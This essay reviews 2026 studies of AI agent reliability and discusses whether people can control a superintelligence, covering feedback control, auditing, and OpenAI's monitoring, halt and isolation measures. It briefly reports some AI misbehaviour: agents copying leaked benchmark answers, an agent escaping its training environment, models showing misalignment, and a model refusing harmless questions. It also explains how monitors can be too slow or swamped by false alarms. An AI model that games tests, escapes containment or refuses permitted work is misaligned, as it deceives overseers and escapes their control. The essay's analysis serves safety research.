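Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then reworded the instructions, made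 tools fail and changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

The metric for outcome consistency shows how they tried to separate reliability from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a proportion p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, the worst possible. One that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and so does one that succeeds only 10% of the time, because it fails almost as consistently as the other succeeds. An agent that always fails at refunds is at least easy to plan around.

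The headline result is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores for all 15 agents. This table compares the least and the most accurate:

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
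| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability (average of the three scores above) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Safety (scored separately) | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability, and much of that reflects a difference in accuracy. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reports 100% confidence therefore gets a score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent scored 0.81. It would have scored 0.80 by always reporting 100% confidence and 0.84 by always reporting 80%. In pairs of one success and one failure, it was more confident about the success only 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

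So the finding of slow progress is, if anything, stronger than the overall scores suggest. Still, the six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable overall, and the highest reliability score, 0.87, belonged to an agent with 74.6% accuracy. Reliability rose moderately in the airline simulation, where an agent has a fixed set of tools, but hardly at all on GAIA's open-ended questions. On GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

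Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem, and so varies more from run to run. The result may also reflect how consistency is measured, since an agent that fails at the same tasks every time counts as consistent. That is presumably why the least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen. When a model improves from never solving a task to sometimes solving it, its consistency falls, and recovers only when the model solves the task nearly every time. The scores fit this pattern. The agent with the lowest score, 0.55, was right about half the time, and the four with the highest scores were right between 74% and 80% of the time.

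The clearest improvement was in safety. The least accurate agent broke a rule in about a third of its tasks, while the most accurate did so in about one in a hundred. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. An AI judge decided what counted as a violation, so these figures also depend on its judgement.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a sufficiently accurate model would not need a separate reliability score, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. But they think agents are far from that point. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the accuracy needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999%. They calculated that reliability would reach 100% in three years if it kept rising at the same rate. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be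 about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

An agent can be inconsistent in what it gets wrong as well as in how often. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether the failures of very capable systems will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or like a "hot mess" that serves no goal at all. They split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the truth, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average:

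error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a tower is 100 metres high and a model estimates its height twice, as 104 and 110 metres. The squared errors are 16 and 100, so the average squared error is 58. The average estimate is 107, so the bias is 7 and its square is 49. Each estimate is 3 away from that average, so the variance is 9. Error-incoherence is therefore 9 ÷ 58, or about 16%.

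Suppose a better model gives the answers 98 and 104. Its average squared error is 10. Its average answer is 101, so its squared bias is 1, its variance is 9, and its error-incoherence is 90%. The better model makes much smaller errors, but a much larger share of its error comes from inconsistency. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model has become less reliable.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They collected about 30 answers or more to each question and used a version of the formula suited to each kind of task.

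For every model and task, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because losing track of a problem may also make a model reason for longer.

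Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a procedure that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the minimum than at reaching it consistently.

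Part of the rise on hard tasks may come from how error-incoherence is calculated. For software repairs, each automatic test counts as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test in a proportion p of runs, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence on that test is p. When a model's pass rate on a test rises from 20% to 90%, its error falls from 0.8 to 0.1, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Larger models may look more incoherent on hard problems because they sometimes solve problems that smaller models always get wrong. This can't easily explain the higher incoherence of the longer runs, which were no more accurate than the shorter ones.

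Inconsistent errors are also easier to reduce. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. In the tower example, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 9 to 1. The better model's error would fall from 10 to 2, but the worse model's only from 58 to 50, because most of its error is bias. Averaging works only when a model can repeat the task, so it doesn't help with an agent's irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

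Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the result is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support the claim about accidents better than the claim about goals, because a model can make consistent errors without pursuing a goal. For example, a model that picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question thirty times has a high bias, but it isn't pursuing anything. Error-incoherence is also only the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so it doesn't measure how much harm the consistent errors would do.

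### The same easy question, many times

The models in that study date from 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google benchmark, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. For one question, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants, which might rename the people, reorder the sentences or change the layout of a picture.

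Each model answered every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate two main figures. The first is the chance that a single answer is right. The second, which they call the reliability floor, is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times.

The five models with the highest floors got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but their floors averaged 85.8%. The last column of this table gives the chance that, if one answer to a question is wrong, three more attempts at the same question will all be wrong too. This chance can be calculated from the published scores.

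| Model | Single answer right | All sixteen right | Three more wrong after one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 63% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 63% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 68% |

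The formula for long tasks explains why the floor is so much lower than the single score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, then with an error rate of 2.2% it would have got all sixteen answers right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because it made nearly all its mistakes on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. For the other 17 models, the chance of three more wrong answers was between about 52% and 71%, with no clear link to ability. They made some of their mistakes on questions they could not do and the rest on questions they sometimes got wrong.

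More capable models usually had a higher floor. Every newer version in the table beat the one it replaced, and Claude Fable's floor rose by 24 percentage points from one version to the next. The smallest and fastest models had the lowest floors, down to 18.6%. But Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-range model, had a higher floor than Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, although the difference is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower floor than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, partly because Opus refused to answer some harmless questions. A high floor also doesn't make a model reliable in every way. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest floor, but it guesses more often than its main rivals when it doesn't know a fact.

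An AI judge classified 73% of the remaining wrong answers as errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to fix these, though it helped much more with mistakes in calculation. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from high to low, its floor on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its floor on vision questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

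Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed on it, so the error rates would be lower on ordinary requests. Four people attempted the original question in each family, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and 90.8% of their answers were right, a lower share than the best models achieved. This figure overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had dropped every family whose original question more than one of the four got wrong. Nobody asked people to answer sixteen times, but if their mistakes were random, they would get all sixteen right only about a fifth of the time.

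### Known odds on unknown failures

The benchmark's results on variants of the same question bear directly on Premise 2. A model that failed on one question in a family was only slightly more likely than usual to fail on the others, so its developers could not use one failure to tell which other versions it would get wrong. Yet the average success rate was nearly the same on the originals and the variants. For the twelve best models, the chance of four right answers out of four differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between the two. Like the casino's owners, the developers of such a model can forecast its success rate without being able to predict individual failures.

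That forecast holds for small changes to simple questions but is weaker for agents on longer tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original success rate. Performance on new kinds of task is even harder to forecast, since an agent's success rate on airline bookings doesn't predict how well it would run a laboratory.

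The three studies seem to disagree about progress. One found that reliability hardly improved, another that errors on hard tasks became less consistent, and the third that the floor rose quickly. Part of the explanation is that 16 of the 18 models on Google's benchmark came out after its questions were finished in July 2026, so they are newer than any model in the other two studies. The studies also measured different things. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately gave no credit for accuracy in their consistency score, and Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error that came from inconsistency, whereas the floor on Google's benchmark rises whenever a model makes fewer mistakes. All three studies are compatible with the view that better models fail less often, and that consistency improves sooner on short, easy tasks than on long, open-ended ones.

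People also tend to give better agents longer tasks, which can cancel the gain. An agent whose error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step will succeed at 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. If its users then give it 1,000-step tasks, its success rate falls back to 37%. Someone who sees only whether the agent finishes its tasks will notice no improvement, even though it makes a tenth as many errors per step.

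### Measuring a system beyond human ability

All these measurements need someone who knows the right answer, or a program that can check it. Such checks will exist for some of a superintelligence's work, like proofs in Lean, but not for its advice on how to run an economy. Researchers could still measure its variance by asking it the same question many times and comparing the answers. They couldn't measure its bias this way, because bias is the distance from the correct answer, which nobody would know.

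Rare failures also take many trials to measure. If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Each model on Google's benchmark gave 3,264 answers. If those answers were independent, a perfect score would have shown an error rate below about one in a thousand. The actual bound would be weaker, because repeated answers to the same question aren't independent. To show that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, its developers would need about three million tasks without a failure. Aviation's target is stricter still, at one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

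A test record is useful only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Researchers at Princeton University describe three ways in which agents could reach the answers to the GAIA benchmark during the original tests. Agents could open a file containing the correct answer, some file names revealed which benchmark they were taking, and copies of the answers were available online. In many cases an agent went straight to an online copy. The researchers closed these loopholes before the final version of the study. A more capable system would be better at finding any loopholes that remained and at recognising a test.

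The studies also provide little evidence about the goals of a superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues note that a model's bias comes from two sources: its failure to do what its training rewarded, and any difference between what the training rewarded and what its developers wanted. They believe the second was negligible in their tasks, which rewarded right answers and working code. They worry that it would come to dominate if the reward were badly chosen. As a model became more capable, its variance and the first kind of bias would shrink towards zero, and it would still consistently pursue the wrong goal.

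## Can people control a system they cannot predict?

If a superintelligence might consistently pursue the wrong goal, people would want to be able to correct it or switch it off. According to Premise 3, they can't do this if they can't predict its behaviour. But a thermostat controls the temperature of a room without predicting anything. It turns on the heating when the room gets too cold, whether because of a frost, an open window or guests leaving, and keeps it on until the room is warm again.

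In feedback control, a controller measures a result, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. It has to detect that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't need to identify the cause.

Feedback works only if the controller can measure what people care about. For example, a thermostat mounted above a radiator will turn the heating off while the rest of the house is still cold.

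The corrective action must also be strong enough. Suppose a house loses 200 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and its boiler supplies at most 5,000 watts. The boiler can keep the house 25 degrees warmer than outside, so it can hold 20°C until the outside temperature falls below −5°C. At −10°C the house will settle at 15°C, however good the thermostat is. Whoever chose the boiler needed to know roughly how cold the winters get, though not the temperature on any particular day.

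Finally, the correction must come in time. Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too cold, and the pipe is long enough that each time you adjust the tap, you still feel water from the previous setting. If you always correct the full error you feel, you will turn the tap too far, and the water will keep swinging between 10 degrees too cold and 10 degrees too hot. If you correct only a quarter of the error each time, the temperature will settle.

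Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule. Control requires good measurement, a quick enough response and some limit on the size of disturbances, but not a forecast of what the system will do next. A defender of the dilemma can reply that nobody knows how large a disturbance a superintelligence could cause. Feedback also corrects an error only after it has begun. That delay hardly matters when a room cools by half a degree, but feedback is no help if people can't undo or survive the first error.

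*On Controllability of AI* quotes the control engineer Edwin Chong, who described the AI problem as one of "controlling controllers" and thought it was not very different in principle from textbook control problems. An important practical difference is that an AI might work against its controller, unlike the weather that a thermostat has to correct for. The paper also quotes the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who wrote that controlling a far more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape control. They added that people have one key advantage, which is that they design the system and can decide its goals.

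### How many responses an overseer needs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, stated a limit on all controllers in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety is that a controller needs as many different responses as there are disturbances to counter. If any single response would let different disturbances lead to different outcomes, then

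number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

Suppose gusts of wind can push a boat off course by any whole number of degrees up to 4 to the left or right, which makes nine possibilities, including no push. The autopilot has three rudder settings, which turn the boat 3 degrees left, 3 degrees right or not at all. If it always picks the best setting, the boat ends up 1 degree to the left, on course or 1 degree to the right. Nine disturbances divided by three responses leaves three outcomes. The autopilot would need nine settings to cancel every gust exactly, but three are enough if being 1 degree off course is acceptable.

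The law seems to support Premise 3, because a superintelligence could act in far more ways than its overseers could match one by one. But overseers don't always need a separate response to each action. Switching off a machine stops it whether it was about to send a misleading email or delete a database, so the condition for Ashby's formula doesn't hold. However, the switch also stops useful work. To block only the harmful actions, overseers have to tell them apart from the harmless ones, and no procedure can do that for every possible program.

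Overseers can also reduce the number of disturbances. A system that can only submit proofs to a checker has far fewer ways to affect the world than one with a bank account. Or they can use other machines to add responses. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards can grow with its models' abilities. People would then have to decide whether they can rely on the defending models, which brings back Premise 2.

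### Criticism that comes too late

Ashby's law covers how many responses a controller has but not how long they take. Time was Wiener's main concern in 1960. He argued that machines can outrun people without being more intelligent, because they already work much faster over a limited range of tasks. People can criticise what a machine does, but their criticism may be useless if it comes long after the machine has finished. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can see it and brake.

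Wiener added that people need both the power to stop a machine and information about when to use that power, because human action depends on feedback. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles and motor nerves may work perfectly but the patient can't sense where the limbs are. The patient has the strength to stand up but can't do it. Similarly, the owner of a machine may have a working off switch but not know when to press it until it is too late.

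In another of his examples, somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unwanted bottles, before learning that the factory should have stopped six months earlier. The main problem is that the owner measured production instead of sales, rather than the factory's speed, since six months is plenty of time to switch it off. Checking the warehouse every month would have been enough to notice the unsold bottles in time.

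When a machine acts too fast for people to respond, they can use an automatic controller. A circuit breaker cuts off the current before anyone could find out which appliance has failed. It needs no intelligence, because a dangerous current is easy to measure. People can also delay the machine's actions, as a bank does when it holds large transfers for a day to give its staff time to ask questions. Both methods work best when somebody can say in advance which quantity or kind of action is dangerous.

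Wiener concluded instead that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to intervene once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. They can't rely on feedback to correct a wrong goal later.

### Governing people

Employers and governments control people they can't predict, usually without watching everyone. They threaten punishment for breaking the law, audit a sample of the accounts, and divide authority so that no one person can do much damage alone.

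Auditing helps a company control fraud without knowing in advance who is dishonest or which payments are false. Suppose auditors examine 5% of the company's payments, chosen at random. If an employee makes 50 fraudulent payments, the chance that none of them is in the sample is only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰).

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied this approach to AI. As The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an outsider's influence. He also wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point in a task. This is sensible advice for current models, because a company that requires a second signature before a new employee can move a million dollars has no reason to exempt a model.

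One objection is that these institutions were designed for people roughly as able as those who check on them. The auditors in the example recognise every false payment they examine. If the fraud were so clever that they recognised only one in ten, the employee's chance of escaping would rise from 8% to about 78%. *On Controllability of AI* quotes a broader version of the objection, which is that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, so they might also lose control if they stop being the smartest beings on the planet.

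The economist Joshua Gans, whom the same paper quotes, treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, wants an agent with different goals to act in the principal's interest. In his model, a control problem arises only if the AI's interests differ from those of whoever switches it on, it wants more resources than agents at or below a given strength possess, and it is more powerful than those agents. Many employees meet the first condition, and an ambitious one may meet the second. But hardly any employee is more powerful than the employer, the police and the courts together, so employees rarely create a control problem in this sense.

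People can sometimes oversee others who are much more capable than they are. Hospital board members who can't perform surgery can still dismiss a bad surgeon, because they can consult other surgeons who are equally skilled and have no reason to protect him. To oversee a superintelligence this way, people would need other AI systems of similar ability that don't share its faults. A copy of the same model wouldn't be enough, because whatever led the original to approve a bad plan would probably lead the copy to approve it too.

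In other ways, machines should be easier to govern than employees. The researcher Tobias Baumann, also quoted in the paper, argues that designers have "complete freedom" to set an artificial agent's internal structure, goals and dealings with the outside world. No employer has that much power over a new recruit. "Complete freedom" is an exaggeration for language models, though, because their developers choose the training but can't simply write in the goals.

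### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy argues that even a machine that follows orders leaves people with an unpleasant choice. *On Controllability of AI* distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
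- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym, because it believes that the passenger would benefit from some exercise.

Each arrangement in this list leaves more decisions to the car than the one before. Yampolskiy concludes that none of them provides both safety and control. He thinks a system under human control is unsafe because people can give it foolish or malicious orders, whereas a system that makes the decisions itself may keep people safe but leaves them without control. He also rejects a fifth arrangement, in which human and machine merge, because the human part would become a bottleneck as the machine improved and would eventually drop out.

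Yampolskiy's argument doesn't depend on Premise 3. Drivers have complete control of an ordinary car, and people can predict it quite well, yet drivers kill themselves and others in it. By his standard, no useful tool combines control with safety. This makes his conclusion hard to deny, but it reveals little about AI in particular.

Most people would also want a mixture of the four. A passenger might prefer implicit control on an ordinary journey, with an emergency button that stops the car at once and a rule that it never exceeds the speed limit. In this way, people can keep a system within chosen limits without making every decision or predicting every detail, such as where on the hard shoulder the car will stop.

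Yampolskiy would reply that a mixture is only partly safe, which is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work. In passing, he calls the control of deterministic systems "a much easier and theoretically solvable problem". Determinism helps engineers reproduce a fault, but a self-improving superintelligence could also be deterministic, and its overseers would still face almost all the same difficulties.

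### The case that a superintelligence would be catastrophic

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that Yudkowsky co-founded, holds a more alarming view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. The argument has four main steps:

1. AI will not stop at the human level of ability.
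2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

MIRI uses the board game Go to support the first step. Within about a year, programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, learnt the game from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI also notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that engineers can redesign a digital system far more easily than evolution can redesign a brain.

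This argument doesn't need Premise 3 either. It relies on the kind of forecast a chess fan makes when they expect a grandmaster to win without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. MIRI is confident that a superintelligence would win against humanity, though nobody could say how. On this view, people would lose control because the machine was too good at reaching its goal, and being unable to foresee its moves would only make their defence harder.

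One reply is that a superintelligence might gain power more slowly than AlphaGo Zero gained skill, which would give people more time to respond. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself in a few days. But a medical trial takes as long as the patients take to recover, however fast the researchers think, and some systems, such as the weather, stay unpredictable to anyone. Still, people might not use the extra time well, and the machine might not need to cure diseases or forecast the weather to do great harm.

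Others deny the third step, that the goals are very likely to be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* quotes Baumann, who put the chance that people will align advanced AI with its operators' goals at about 90%, then lowered it to 80% to allow for other people's opinions. He expected companies to spend heavily on the problem once it became obvious. The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly pointed to commercial pressure, since one household robot that cooked the cat would ruin the industry. These opinions are several years old. Commercial pressure also works best on faults that customers notice, so it would do little about a system that behaved well until it was too powerful to correct.

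Yudkowsky himself once thought the problem solvable. The paper quotes his remark that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people will be able to learn from their mistakes. Baumann treats alignment as an engineering challenge, and engineers usually make progress by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky's condition that failure carry no penalty matters because a superintelligence that fails might leave no one able to fix it.

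Experience in 2026 gives some support to both sides. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". This supports MIRI's claim that current methods don't reliably produce the intended goals. But the developers noticed the misalignment and stopped some of the work, which is encouraging for defenders of feedback control, at least for models that aren't yet superintelligent.

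### Watching, isolating and stopping

OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development* says the pause followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. According to Axios, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause.

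OpenAI's monitoring is feedback control in several stages. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the company's staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

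The stages matter because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in a million is dangerous, and a detector catches nearly all of these but also flags one harmless action in a thousand. The staff would get about a thousand false alarms for every real one. They would have a working off switch but, like Wiener's patient, no good information about when to use it. Later stages have to remove almost all the false alarms without discarding the real one.

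An alert is also useless if nothing happens afterwards. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that one alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop. The company has since built a central halt system, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system connects all the computers on which OpenAI runs models for research, and it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself breaks down, the models stop too.

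Thirty-five seconds is fast for people, but the decision takes much longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the model can keep running for about an hour. An agent that acts once every five seconds would take more than 700 actions in that time. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, makes Wiener's point about a similar service, warning that an action may be complete before the monitoring identifies a concern and that stopping the model does not undo it.

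That is a good reason to limit in advance what a model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. During research, the company keeps its models in isolated environments, and it now trains its most advanced ones without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to work out first what the model was trying to do.

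OpenAI also wants developers to justify each major training run before they continue it. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases for training as an aim that the company has not yet reached, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of AI ability. Engineers designing a new aircraft can draw on decades of evidence about metal fatigue, but evidence about last year's AI model may not apply to this year's.

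Microsoft's approach focuses on the model's own conduct. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, a model that needs a file it has no permission to open should report that it can't finish the job. The ranking matters because a system whose only goal is to finish its task has a reason to avoid shutdown, which would prevent it from finishing.

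The code requires something close to the subservience that Wiener thought incompatible with complete intelligence. Whether a model will obey the code depends on training. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the company published it in September, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

These measures take different premises for granted:

| Measure | Accepts | Rejects |
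|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and the halt system | Premise 1: nobody can list a model's actions in advance, so somebody has to watch them | Premise 3 |
| Isolation from the internet | Premises 1 and 2: engineers shouldn't rely on a model they can't foresee, so they limit what it can reach | Premise 3 |
| Safety cases | Premise 1, for particular actions | Premise 2: evidence can justify relying on a system without a forecast of each action |
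| Microsoft's draft code | Premise 1, for the model's methods | Premises 2 and 3: a model can keep to the rules and accept shutdown even when its methods surprise people |

Premise 4 plays no part in any of them, because nobody fully understands the models to which they apply.

### A limit on the gap

Another way to keep control is to stop the gap in ability between people and AI from growing too large. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

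Their reasoning comes close to Premise 3. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." But they treat the premise as a matter of degree. If it were true of every system people can't predict, no threshold would be safe to pass. Their proposal makes sense only if people can control a somewhat superhuman machine but might lose control of a vastly superhuman one.

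The limits would also have to bind everyone. *On Controllability of AI* describes a global version of the control problem, in which every advanced AI must remain under control because a single exception could be dangerous. Altman and Brockman also have a commercial reason to want shared rules. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports their argument that cautious companies will fall behind without such rules. They said that another pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from its training environment, had come "at a real competitive cost". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

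For a yardstick, they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is

exp(average of −ln p),

where −ln p is the pre-training penalty for a token to which the model gave probability p. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ.

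Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. A model can learn to carry out long tasks this way without getting better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

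Kaplan's objection is serious, because a controller stabilizes whatever it measures, even if that is the wrong quantity. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure either.
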